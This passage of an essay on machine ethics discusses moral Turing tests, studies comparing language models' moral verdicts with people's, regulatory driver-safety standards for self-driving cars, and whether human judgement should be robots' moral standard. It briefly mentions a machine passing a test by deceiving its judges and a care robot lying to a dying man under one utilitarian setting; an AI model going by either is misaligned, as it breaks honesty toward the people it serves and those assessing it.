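Researchers could put a robot in charge of the virtual car that the hurried drivers steered, and count how often it hits an obstacle when the other lane is empty. It would be harder to compare its choices with theirs when both lanes are occupied, because people disagree about which choice is right. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a "moral Turing test" to get around such disagreements.

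### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The moral Turing test limits the conversation to morality. If questioners identify the machine no more often than they would by guessing, the machine counts as a moral agent by this standard. People can use the test without first agreeing on whether Kant's or Bentham's ethical theory is correct.

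Showing that questioners are only guessing is surprisingly hard. Suppose they identify the machine 56 times out of 100. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in seven, so the machine would probably pass. If they identify it 560 times out of 1,000, the chance of doing as well by tossing a coin is less than one in 10,000, and the machine fails. The rate is 56% in both cases, so a machine may pass only because the experiment was small.

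Allen and colleagues saw that judging a machine by conversation may also give too much credit for explaining oneself well. A follower of Mill could say that helping someone is right whether or not the helper can explain it. They therefore considered showing judges paired descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with every clue to their identity removed. But judges might recognise the machine because it consistently behaved better, and it would be odd to fail it for that. In the comparative moral Turing test, judges instead decide whether one of the two agents acted less morally. The machine passes if they do not rate its conduct as worse than the person's.

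The result can depend on how the experimenters combine the judges' verdicts. Suppose judges compare a robot with a person in 100 emergencies. In 90 of them the robot does slightly better, sparing somebody a bruise, and in the other ten it lets somebody die whom the person would have saved. Judges who vote on each pair will prefer the robot by 90 to 10, although ten more people would die if it were used. A stricter test could require the robot never to do worse than the person, but then a machine that saved hundreds of people would fail because of one unlucky case. As with the ASIMOV benchmark, a utilitarian would weight each verdict by the harm at stake.

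Judges also need to know what each agent knew. In the collapsed building, the robot that goes to the group of three usually fails. A judge who reads only that it left a woman to die and saved nobody will probably rate it below a rescuer who got her out, even though the robot's choice had the higher expected utility.

The experimenters have good reason to hide which agent is the machine. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo randomly assigned 5,904 people to read about actions performed by either a person or a machine. They judged machines more harshly for physical harm and people more harshly for unfairness. A judge who knew which agent was the machine might therefore rate a robot and a driver differently even if both hit the same cyclist in the same way.

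### What imitation hides

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that passing for a person, the aim of Turing's test, is the wrong aim for a moral test, even one that looks at actions instead of conversation. A machine could pass by deceiving its judges or by reaching acceptable decisions through bad reasoning.

Suppose one rescue robot counts people and goes to the largest group, while another goes to the strongest source of heat. In a cold building they make the same choices, because three people give off more heat than one, so a judge who sees only their actions cannot tell them apart. Their choices can differ in a burning building, where the heat-seeking robot drives into the fire.

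Arnold and Scheutz also object that a machine can match a person while doing much worse than it could. A rescue robot that doesn't use its sensor for detecting heartbeats through concrete may still do as well as a human rescuer, and so pass.

They instead propose verification, in which engineers would design the robot to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions, so that inspectors could follow its reasoning and predict what it will do. This suits Winfield's robots better than a neural network. It also brings back the disagreement that Allen and colleagues wanted to avoid, because inspectors have to know which norms to look for. Inspectors would at least discover that one of the robots was following heat, whichever norms they chose.

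### How language models compare with people

Researchers have run several moral Turing tests on language models, whose answers people can read and rate, but nobody has run one on rescue robots. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, a leading model at the time, without telling them the source. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better than people's on almost every measure, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked which evaluations came from a computer, participants did significantly better than chance.

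GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were too good. Allen and colleagues had foreseen something close to this result. But Aharoni and colleagues measured how people rated written answers, so GPT-4's fluent writing may have influenced the ratings. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may accept harmful moral advice from such a model without questioning it.

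In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared a later model, GPT-4o, with a higher standard, a professional ethicist. They asked 900 Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that compared Appiah's advice on 20 dilemmas with GPT-4's. The researchers tried to remove the effect of style by giving the model one of his replies as an example of how he writes.

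Appiah is only one columnist, and another ethicist might have given different advice, so a model's agreement with him would show only that it resembles him. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes a similar point about MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from an expert's verdicts. The program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it would approximate the views of whoever had trained it.

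Judges' beliefs about who wrote an answer also affect how much they agree with it. In *A moral Turing test*, 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, a model older than GPT-4, gave a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification for dilemmas such as the footbridge case. Another 153 people then tried to tell whether a person or GPT-3.5 had written each answer. They found this difficult, and they agreed more with answers they believed a person had written. Hiding the source therefore does not completely remove the bias, because judges still guess who wrote each answer.

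### Which verdicts the models give

In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested whether models make the same choices as people, which ratings of quality don't measure. They compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a rule conflicted with the greater good, the models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting.

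In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, while people did not. If a rescue robot asked such a model "Should I drive over the slab?", it would probably answer "no", but it might also answer "no" to "Should I keep off the slab?" The robot's conduct would then depend on which question its programmer had written. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from posts on Reddit, with 491 people for comparison. Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely cause.

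Models seem to exaggerate other human biases too. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o relied more on faces than human participants did when judging people's competence. If this tendency is general, a robot that learned its ethics from human writing might exaggerate our errors.

Models' moral judgments can also change after they discuss a dilemma with each other. In 2025 Anita Keshmirian and colleagues gave dilemmas to six models, first alone and then in groups of two or three. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit others, all six rated the harm as more acceptable after a discussion. Groups of people shift in the same direction, apparently because they focus more on outcomes. The groups of models seemed instead to give less weight to rules against harm, or to become more impartial.

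Language models therefore can't simply be called more or less utilitarian than people. A designer could make a robot's decisions more utilitarian by having two copies of its model discuss them first, without retraining the model. But discussion takes time, so the same robot might be more utilitarian when it has a minute to decide than when it must decide at once.

Many such comparisons may also be less reliable than they look. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that a model's answers could change when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up. We would not expect new labels to change a person's mind about who should die, although the order of the options may also influence her.

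Some models refuse to choose in a moral dilemma. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, published in 2026, tested ChatGPT and Sonnet on dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies, using the same wording and rating scales. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to pick one of the options. The comparison required this, but it means that some of the recorded verdicts are answers the model would not have given without that instruction. A robot's refusal would also have consequences, because the trapped people would keep running out of air while it declined to choose.

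### Written cases and real deadlines

In all these studies, the models gave opinions about written cases, and neither they nor the people they were compared with had to act before a deadline. The writer of a case has also already picked out many of the facts that matter. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) summarises a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models. The vast majority used prepared scenarios that draw attention to whatever matters morally, so they did not test "moral sensitivity", the ability to notice such things among many irrelevant details. A model given a written dilemma about a collapsed building can read that three people are trapped on the left, but a robot at the site would have to notice that a grey shape in its camera image is a hand.

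*Position* (2026) also points out that most tests measure whether a model shares people's values, meaning their broad priorities, and few measure whether it can apply the norms that turn those values into a judgement about a particular case. A model may rank life above property, as people do, but still be unable to judge whether a robot may break down a stranger's door because it heard a cough.

*ABHBench* (2026) comes somewhat closer to testing action. It builds on *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids, and has the model decide as the agent in the situation instead of commenting on somebody else's. But the game has set decision points, so the model does not have to recognize for itself when to decide. If a robot recognizes this too late, it has already allowed something to happen by not acting.

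A fair comparison would put a person and a robot in the same emergency, with the same information and the same deadline, and record what each did. Vehicle regulators have come closest to this, because they need to know whether a self-driving car is as safe as one driven by a person.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall than they would be otherwise. British law already judged human drivers by a similar standard. A person commits careless driving if their driving falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous driving if it falls far below.

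This standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is also vague, which is a problem for engineers. A jury can decide after a crash whether a driver was careful, but an engineer needs to know before the car goes on sale how quickly it must brake. The Act left such details to later rules, and in June 2025 the British government said it aimed to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, officials are still working out in 2026 what the standard will require.

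The United Nations has already put numbers on a similar driver. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It includes a model of a competent and careful driver, which regulators use to decide which collisions the system should be able to prevent. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car by about 7.6 metres per second every second. If v is the car's speed in metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is roughly

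v × (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3) + v² / (2 × 7.6)

The 0.3 seconds is half of the 0.6 seconds the brakes take to build up, because they work at half strength on average during that time. At 60 kilometres per hour, or 16.7 metres per second, the car travels about 24 metres before the brakes take full effect and 18 more while stopping, 42 in all.

Suppose the vehicle in front swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary one 35 metres ahead. The modelled driver hits it at about 38 kilometres per hour, so a careful and competent person could not have prevented the collision by braking. But a car that starts to brake after 0.2 seconds instead of 1.15 would stop in about 27 metres. If that car delayed braking and hit the stationary vehicle, it would have done as well as the human model but much worse than it could. Arnold and Scheutz feared this kind of result. The British requirement to make the roads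 safer overall gives regulators some grounds to ask for more.

By the same figures, a robot has 1.15 seconds for moral reasoning if it is to react as fast as the model. Winfield's consequence engine could make about 70 forecasts in that time. If the car had to wait three seconds for a vision-language model to reply, it would travel 50 metres before braking.

A fixed reaction time is too simple, because people react quickly to some dangers and slowly to others. Engineers at the self-driving car company Waymo have built a more realistic model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. The model's reaction time depends on how quickly it becomes clear that the driver's expectations were wrong. This is clear at once when a child runs into the road, but takes longer when a car drifts slowly across a lane, because the car might be about to drift back. In simulations of real fatal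 crashes from Chandler, Arizona, this model prevented 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The company was testing its own product, but it compared it with a demanding standard, since no real driver is always looking the right way.

These models measure how well a driver avoids harm, but hardly cover whose harm she should avoid. In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist, one path led to fewer injuries and the other shared the risk more equally. As far as reaction times are concerned, a car could meet the British and UN standards on either path. If regulators wanted to use a careful and competent person as the standard for choosing between the paths, they would have to find out what such a person does, though she has probably never thought about the choice.

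### Does it matter why the robot did it?

Some philosophers would not be satisfied even if a robot matched careful and competent people in every emergency. In a 2015 paper about autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, and that machines therefore cannot reproduce it. They also argued that if a machine did make the same decisions as a good person, or better ones, those decisions would still be morally deficient in one respect, because the machine could not make them for the right reasons. They compared it to a sociopathic soldier who follows all the laws of war but cares nothing about the people those laws protect. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even if we knew he would never break a rule.

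Robert Sparrow and Carissa Véliz give different accounts of what machines lack as moral decision-makers. Sparrow argued in 2021 that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, who has to live with what she decides, and that the force of what someone says about ethics depends partly on the life she has led. A machine has no such life. In an earlier work, *Can machines be people*, he suggested that machines would need to be capable of much richer and subtler relationships with us before they could count as persons. Véliz, also in 2021, compared algorithms to "moral zombies", which behave like moral agents but feel nothing. She thinks an agent must be able to feel pleasure and pain to understand why hurting someone matters.

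Beavers (2011) worries about what happens to morality if we ignore such objections. If passing the moral Turing test is enough, then a moral agent doesn't need conscience or intention, and being responsible means only having caused something, as a falling rock can.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins illustrate the difference between good behaviour and morality with a therapy dog in a home for elderly people. The staff train the dog to be safe and reliable, but nobody would think the training had made it moral. The comparison applies well to a robot with fixed precautions, but less well to one that compares what would happen to each person under each of its options, because dogs don't make such comparisons.

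Functionalists reply that only the workings of an agent's internal states matter, not what those states are made of or whether they feel like anything. The two rescue robots show why this standard requires more than the right output. The heat-seeking robot made the right choices in a cold building, but the number of people influenced those choices only through the heat. The other robot would have changed its choice if the people had moved, so in a functional sense it was responding to a morally relevant fact. That may be what Moor hopes for when he says that robots might one day act from ethical principles, not just according to them. An inspector could test for this difference by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the robot's decision changes.

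Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a version of this view. He argues that a moral agent must have intentional states, which he understands functionally, must respond to moral reasons, and must be autonomous, but need not be conscious. He argues partly from the claim that people competently recognise moral agents without knowing whether those agents are conscious. One reply is that we do know that other people are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. This restriction makes the argument easier to defend but also weakens it, because there are few non-humans that we confidently regard as moral agents. A critic can also say that moral agency may require consciousness even if we have trouble checking for it. The argument therefore gives some reason to doubt Véliz's view but does not refute it.

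A person born unable to feel physical pain is perhaps a better counterexample to the simplest form of Véliz's view. Such a person can fully understand that they should not burn somebody, and can act for that reason. But they have other feelings, and Véliz could say that those are enough for moral understanding.

Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* defends the test as a sufficient condition for acting morally. A utilitarian can agree that the act is moral without taking a position on the agent. Mill said that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of a reward. His motive is evidence of his character and of what he will do next time. So if utilitarianism is correct, the rescue robot acts rightly when it goes to the three people, whatever, if anything, is going on inside it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would have to say that the robot's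 rescue was worse in some respect than the same rescue by a person, but it is hard to say for whom it was worse.

Motives matter when we decide whom to blame. Gudmunsen thinks that typical machines are not yet moral agents because they rely on moral deference, which means taking someone else's word for what is right. A robot that uses weights chosen by its designer resembles a person who does whatever a wise friend tells her without working out why. She may do a lot of good that way, but she could question her friend, whereas the robot cannot question its designer. If the robot drives over the slab and kills the woman underneath, her family will want an explanation from the people who chose the weights.

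## Should human judgement be the standard for robots?

If a rescue robot crushes somebody and her family demand an explanation, its designers could answer that they built it to do what most people would want. This answer relies on the human benchmark, the use of human moral judgement or conduct as the standard a robot must match. Whether it is a good answer depends partly on what the designers used the benchmark for.

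### Four uses of the human benchmark

The designers of the rescue robot could use human judgement in four ways:

- As a target to copy: they find out what people would do, or would approve of, and build the robot to do the same.
- As a minimum to reach: they require the robot to do at least as well as a competent human rescuer and leave it free to do better, much as British law treats self-driving cars.
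- As evidence about what is right: if nearly everyone thinks it wrong to drive over the slab, they count this as a reason against doing it, which stronger reasons might outweigh.
- As a source of public legitimacy: the robot will make life-and-death choices about people who never agreed to this, so they seek the public's approval first.

An objection can rule out one of these uses of human judgement without ruling out the others. A robot can exceed a minimum standard without making decisions as people do, and a public vote can give designers permission to follow a policy that later turns out to be mistaken.

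Designers also have to decide which human judgements to use. A rescuer may do one thing in an emergency and recommend another the next day. People may also want something different from a robot than from a person. Hidalgo's participants judged machines more harshly than people for physical harm, so a designer who copied their views about human rescuers might build a robot they disapproved of.

The main argument for copying human judgement is that nobody can write down everything we value. Muehlhauser and Helm use examples from moral philosophy, and evidence from moral psychology and neuroeconomics, to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. Arvan's *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* describes a related trilemma, in which a programmed ethical requirement turns out too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable. Suppose the requirement is "do not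 harm people". A robot that applies it strictly will not pull a woman from the rubble if doing so might break her arm. A robot with plenty of discretion could excuse almost any harm as a way to prevent a worse one, and a robot that learned the exceptions from examples might do something nobody expected. People usually apply such a rule sensibly, which makes copying them appealing.

### People are biased and partial

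One argument against the benchmark starts from human faults:

1. People's moral judgements often favour themselves, their friends and their own group.
2. A robot that copies these judgements will favour the same people.
3. A robot should not favour them.
4. Therefore, a robot should not copy people's moral judgements.

Good evidence supports the first premise, including the finding that the students were far more willing to help a friend than a stranger. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies by eight authors to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. In it, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson trace this favouritism to evolution and think engineers can build machines without it.

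Someone can defend favouritism in people and still want a robot to be impartial. Many people think a mother may save her own child before two strangers. Her relationship with the child gives her this permission, and a public rescue robot has no such relationship with the people it rescues.

Designers can also avoid copying the judgements of people who have something to gain. The Andersons' programs learn from cases where applied ethicists find the right answer clear. The Andersons also suggest asking how we would want machines to treat us. They compare this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society. Both methods should reduce the influence of self-interest, but neither will remove a prejudice shared by everyone consulted.

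Shared prejudice matters most when designers use popular judgement as evidence. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40% in cases involving foreigners, the majority will be right in only about 2% of those cases. A large survey can be strong evidence on one question but misleading on another. Designers should trust it less where they have independent reasons to suspect a common bias, for example when changing only the victim's nationality changes people's verdicts.

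Human bias is less of a problem when human judgement is only the minimum standard for robots. Regulators can compare the robot with a fair-minded rescuer, just as they chose a careful driver over the average one, and the robot can always do better. A standard based on human judgement can also be legitimate despite considerable bias, since voters are partial too and we still accept election results. However, a majority's approval will do little to justify a robot to a minority that it rescues last.

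### People disagree

A second argument would apply even if nobody were biased:

1. To copy human judgement, a robot needs one verdict for each case.
2. In many cases, people give different verdicts.
3. The verdicts themselves do not determine whose should count or how to combine them.
4. Therefore, someone has to choose, and the robot's standard is partly that person's judgement.

The largest collection of such verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors an unavoidable crash and asked whom a driverless car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on 40 million decisions gathered in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, which works out at roughly 17 decisions each.

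Worldwide, people most clearly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences varied, and the researchers found three clusters of countries. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* describes the western cluster as Europe and North America, the southern as Central and South America, and the eastern as East Asian and Middle Eastern countries with Confucian and Islamic backgrounds. People in the southern cluster were more inclined than those in the eastern one to spare the young. A manufacturer that wanted its cars to follow local opinion might therefore have to change their settings when they crossed from one country to another.

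The sample is huge but not representative, because the participants were people who found the website and chose to answer. According to MIT News, only 130 of the countries and territories supplied at least a hundred responses, so about a hundred supplied fewer. Some 490,000 participants, or about one in five, gave details such as their age, income and religion. These characteristics made no marked difference to their answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows whether the same is true of people who never visited the site. Collecting another 40 million decisions in the same way would reduce the random error, which is already tiny, but would not make the sample more representative.

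Even with a perfect sample, the method of combining answers can determine the result. Suppose 900 people in one country and 50 in each of two others say whether a car should hit an old man to spare a child. In the large sample 60% say yes, and in each of the small ones 20% do. The overall share in favour is 56% if every respondent counts equally, but 33% if every country does.

With three options, majority voting may give no answer at all. Suppose a robot can save only one of a child, a nurse and a pensioner, and three equally large groups rank them differently:

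- child, nurse, pensioner
- nurse, pensioner, child
- pensioner, child, nurse

Two-thirds of people prefer saving the child to saving the nurse, two-thirds prefer the nurse to the pensioner, and two-thirds prefer the pensioner to the child. Whichever of the three the robot saves, two-thirds of people would have preferred it to save a particular one of the others.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that people agree on many moral questions. Killing for fun is wrong under every plausible moral theory, and there is broad consensus on the laws of war and the principles of medical ethics. They add that people have to act despite their disagreements, so robots can too. In their view, disagreement affects how engineers should build moral machines but is no reason not to build them. That seems right, but it does not help a designer who wants to copy human judgement decide which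 judgement to copy when people disagree.

The Andersons would let robots act alone only where there is consensus about what they ought to do. This is sensible for a household robot, because it can usually ask somebody. But if human rescuers cannot enter the collapsed building, keeping the robot out means that all four people die, and people would disagree about that policy too.

Setting a minimum standard requires less agreement than setting a target. People who rank the child, the nurse and the pensioner differently can still agree that the robot must not leave all three behind while it decides, as Winfield's rescue robot often did. Designers can build such requirements into the robot first and leave the disputed choices to some other method.

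The disagreement should make designers less confident in their own moral views. Awad and colleagues found that the differences between countries correlate with their institutions and cultural traits. If a designer would probably hold a different view had she grown up elsewhere, she has some reason to doubt her own. But this does not make all the verdicts equally good. People in different places may also have good reasons to want different rules. For example, old people in one country may depend much more on walking along roads than those in another.

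A moral standard for robots can be legitimate without everyone agreeing on the verdict, as long as the people who lose the argument can accept how it was decided. Awad and colleagues hope their data will contribute to "global, socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". But the people who will encounter a robot in Osaka have the best claim to a say about it, and a worldwide average mostly reflects the views of people who never will encounter it.

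### What most people approve of may be wrong

Suppose everybody did agree. A critic could still object:

1. A survey shows which acts people approve of.
2. People can approve of a wrong act, as many once approved of slavery.
3. Therefore, a robot that does what people approve of may act wrongly.

Delphi, a language model released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2021, is an example of the approach under attack. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on about 1.7 million human judgements, mostly about everyday situations described in a line or two. Visitors typed in an act and received a short verdict. Helping a friend was good, for example, but helping a friend spread fake news was not. The researchers presented Delphi as a model of people's judgements, not as a moral authority. Critics, including Zeerak Talat and colleagues, objected that this blurs the difference between describing people's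 moral views and saying what is right. When Delphi replied "it's wrong", it was predicting what the people who supplied its training data would say.

Visitors also discovered that Delphi might approve of terrible acts, even genocide, when they added "if it makes everybody happy". Hardly anyone would have given that verdict, so Delphi had failed to predict human judgement in a case unlike those it had learned from. The verdict was also bad utilitarianism, because "everybody" includes the victims. A robot that learns from people's verdicts may therefore go wrong because the people were wrong, or because it generalised wrongly from their verdicts.

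The objection shows that copying common opinion does not guarantee right action. It is weaker against using human judgement as evidence, because philosophers also test moral theories against human judgements. Conitzer (2023) mentions a case in which a simplistic act utilitarianism would have us kill a patient with a minor illness and give his organs to others who will die without them. Most people take this as a reason to reject that version of the theory. Conitzer contrasts ethics with logic, where a clean mathematical framework lets software prove some theorems. Without a similar framework for ethics, a critic who dismissed all human judgement would lose the main grounds for preferring one moral theory to another, including the judgement that suffering is bad.

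Philosophers give most weight to considered judgements, which people form with the relevant facts, enough time and no personal stake. In the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, they revise their theories to fit these judgements, and sometimes revise a judgement because it conflicts with a theory that explains many other judgements. Delphi's one-line cases were poor material for this because they left out most of the facts a careful person would ask about.

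A utilitarian can use the same method to defend killing the patient. She might say that our horror makes sense in real hospitals, where people would find out about the killing and patients would be frightened away, but not in the imaginary case. This reply is fair if she has independent evidence about where the reaction came from, but not if she explains away every judgement that conflicts with her theory and keeps every one that supports it.

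Human judgement can also lead to principles that people had not noticed. Formosa and Ryan report the Andersons' claim that their medical ethics program, MedEthEx, found a principle nobody had explicitly stated before. If the principle is sound, doctors can use it to correct their judgements in new cases, so a robot trained on human verdicts need not repeat every error in them. But somebody still has to check the principle, and the only check may be more human judgement.

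Common opinion can also set a minimum too low. In a society where people thought it acceptable to leave servants behind in a fire, a robot that did so would match a respectable human rescuer. Regulators can guard against this by defining the minimum by results, such as how many people of each group survive. The objection is weaker against legitimacy, because a parliament can legitimately pass a mistaken law. But a vote to leave the servants behind would not entitle anyone to build that robot.

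### Human rules fit human limits

So far the trouble has come from faults in people's judgements. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short paper from a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, suggests that a robot might have reason to decide differently even if people decide as well as they can. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* argues roughly as follows:

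1. The appropriate decision procedure for a moral agent depends on what that agent is capable of.
2. Some artificial agents have different capacities from people.
3. Therefore, some artificial agents should use different decision procedures from people.

A driving example with invented figures shows why this is plausible. Drivers often learn to brake in a straight line instead of swerving around an obstacle. Suppose that braking leads to an injury 20% of the time, and that swerving leads to one 60% of the time if the driver loses control but never if she keeps it. A person who loses control in half of her swerves has a 30% chance of injuring somebody if she swerves, so she should brake. A robot car that loses control in one swerve out of ten has only a 6% chance, so it should swerve, even though it has the same goal of avoiding injuries.

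The workshop paper also applies its conclusion to the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it. A guest who keeps checking whether she is enjoying a party will probably enjoy it less. A robot that monitors the guests' enjoyment avoids this problem because it has no enjoyment of its own, but the guests could easily enjoy the party less if they noticed the monitoring.

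Differences in capacity can also favour stricter rules for robots. A robot whose camera cannot tell a sleeping person from a pile of clothes should never drive over either, whereas a human driver could safely drive over the clothes. Such differences support more calculation only for robots that perceive and calculate well enough to benefit from it.

Kanwal and colleagues make a related argument against imitation. If human morality reflects the limits of human brains, they say, a machine that directly imitates our judgements risks reproducing those limits. They would rather copy the relationship between resources and moral capacity, so that a machine with more computing power considers more people or looks further ahead. Children widen their concern and learn to coordinate several points of view as they grow up, and Kanwal and colleagues want machines to continue this development.

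Their argument requires a moral objective against which to measure improvement. If a designer takes that objective from human judgement, human judgement is still the standard, but for the goal rather than for individual decisions. They also describe the implications for artificial systems as "primarily diagnostic rather than prescriptive", so their model may help her see where a robot's reasoning fails but does not specify which values to give it.

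Such limits weaken the case for copying how people decide, but human judgement can still serve as a minimum standard, since nobody minds if a car with better control causes fewer injuries. Human rules also remain useful as evidence, provided that designers ask why people have them. The rule "brake in a straight line" is evidence that losing control is dangerous, but not that a car that rarely loses control should follow it.

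Defenders of the benchmark can reply that people can more easily predict and challenge behaviour that resembles their own. In the driving example, suppose that a cyclist beside the car expects it to stay in its lane, and that swerving has a further 15% chance of injuring her. Expected injuries from swerving rise from 0.06 to 0.21, slightly more than the 0.2 from braking, so the car should brake after all. A utilitarian robot will have to follow some human rules because the people around it expect it to.

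However, resemblance is only one way to make a machine predictable, and a lift is predictable without behaving like a person. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield proposes that an elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer. She could then learn what to expect even if the robot decided quite differently from a human carer. Formosa and Ryan distinguish this reliability from the trust we place in friends, which depends on understanding why they act. Familiar reasons help with both, and they also help her to object. If the robot says that it left her on the floor because another patient was bleeding, she can dispute whether that was a good reason, whereas she could do little with 10,000 simulation results.

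Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people distrust advisers that give utilitarian advice, even though they expect it from machines. Public reactions involve more than a simple preference for machines that resemble us. This distrust does not show that the advice is wrong, but designers who want public consent have to address it. People may refuse to let a machine make decisions about them even if they always expected it to calculate.

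### What designers must decide without the benchmark

A designer who rejects the human benchmark needs something else to put in its place, and choosing utilitarianism still leaves her a great deal to decide. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, describe numerous "free variables" in consequentialist theories, which are settings about which people's intuitions conflict. pedrochaves and Kaj_Sotala (2013), in *Moral Divergence*, summarise the problem in a wiki entry. Besides the comparison of one person's utility with another's, the open choices include:

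- how much each degree of pleasure or pain is worth
- what counts as a preference, and whether a person must really get what she wants or only feel that she has
- whether to add up utilities or take their average

These details can determine whether a robot tells the truth or rescues anybody. Suppose a dying man longs for his son to call. If only the feeling of satisfaction matters, a care robot should tell him that his son has called, whether or not it is true. But if the preference itself has to be satisfied, a lie does nothing to satisfy it.

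Averaging can lead to an even stranger result. Suppose a town's 100 people have an average well-being of 50, and a trapped woman, not counted in that average, will have a well-being of 20 if she survives. Rescuing her raises the total from 5,000 to 5,020 but lowers the average among the living to about 49.7. A robot that maximised this average would leave her in the rubble. Averaging over the whole lives of everyone who ever lives avoids this result, because her extra years then add to the average, but the robot's designer has to notice the problem before choosing this better version.

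She must also decide who counts. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* defines the good as fulfilling preferences, and proposes a continuous scale of moral standing instead of a sharp line between beings that matter and those that do not. Suppose a robot can try to save either one person, with a 50% chance of success, or three dogs, with a 90% chance of saving them all. If each dog counts for a tenth as much as a person, trying to save the dogs has an expected value of 0.27, compared with 0.5 for the person, so the robot tries to save the person. If each dog counts for a fifth as much, the value for the dogs rises to 0.54 and the robot chooses them. Most people would be appalled by that second choice, but few philosophers could explain why a tenth is more accurate than a fifth.

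People who believe in different versions of consequentialism recommend rather similar acts, but Shulman and colleagues do not expect machines with different settings to agree in the same way. People's moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and the principles they state are mostly justifications produced afterwards. A philosopher who believes in maximising the average will still run to help when she hears a cry from the rubble, but a robot that had only her stated principle would have no such intuition to make it help.

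A machine that learns the intuitions from examples may generalise from them wrongly, as Delphi later did. Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics needs help from moral psychology to succeed fully. So the designer who rejected human judgement as a target still consults it as evidence, to find settings that do not lead to absurd results. This is reasonable, but she should publish the settings she chooses. Otherwise people affected by the robot will have no chance to argue for other settings, such as a tenth or a fifth.

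### Would machines reason better than people?

Some researchers think human judgement is too low a standard because machines could surpass us morally. In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips wrote that few people live as moral saints but that "a robot could". The philosopher Eric Dietrich even suggested that humans should make way for better machines. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, these researchers argue that a machine would always be impartial, unemotional, consistent and rational, and would never tire.

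Avoiding human faults such as bias, anger and fatigue helps a robot judge well only if it can already recognise what matters in a situation. A thermostat is impartial, calm and tireless, but it cannot make moral judgements. Designers also cannot assume impartiality, because language models learn some human biases from their training and may exaggerate them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise three objections. First, they argue that a machine could be morally better than people only by some standard of moral truth, and philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist or can be known. If a machine produced a moral claim that nobody had recognised before, we would have to accept it on faith. Second, they argue that good moral judgement may need emotions. Third, they argue that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them.

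Formosa and Ryan answer the objection about moral truth with an example of a split-second choice. A car must either swerve into a tree, killing the person inside, or carry on and kill a child. A human driver can only react by instinct, but a computer may have time to weigh moral considerations. Formosa and Ryan think it is better to do so before a life-and-death decision, so the car could act better than the driver. This conclusion does not require moral truths that are independent of human attitudes.

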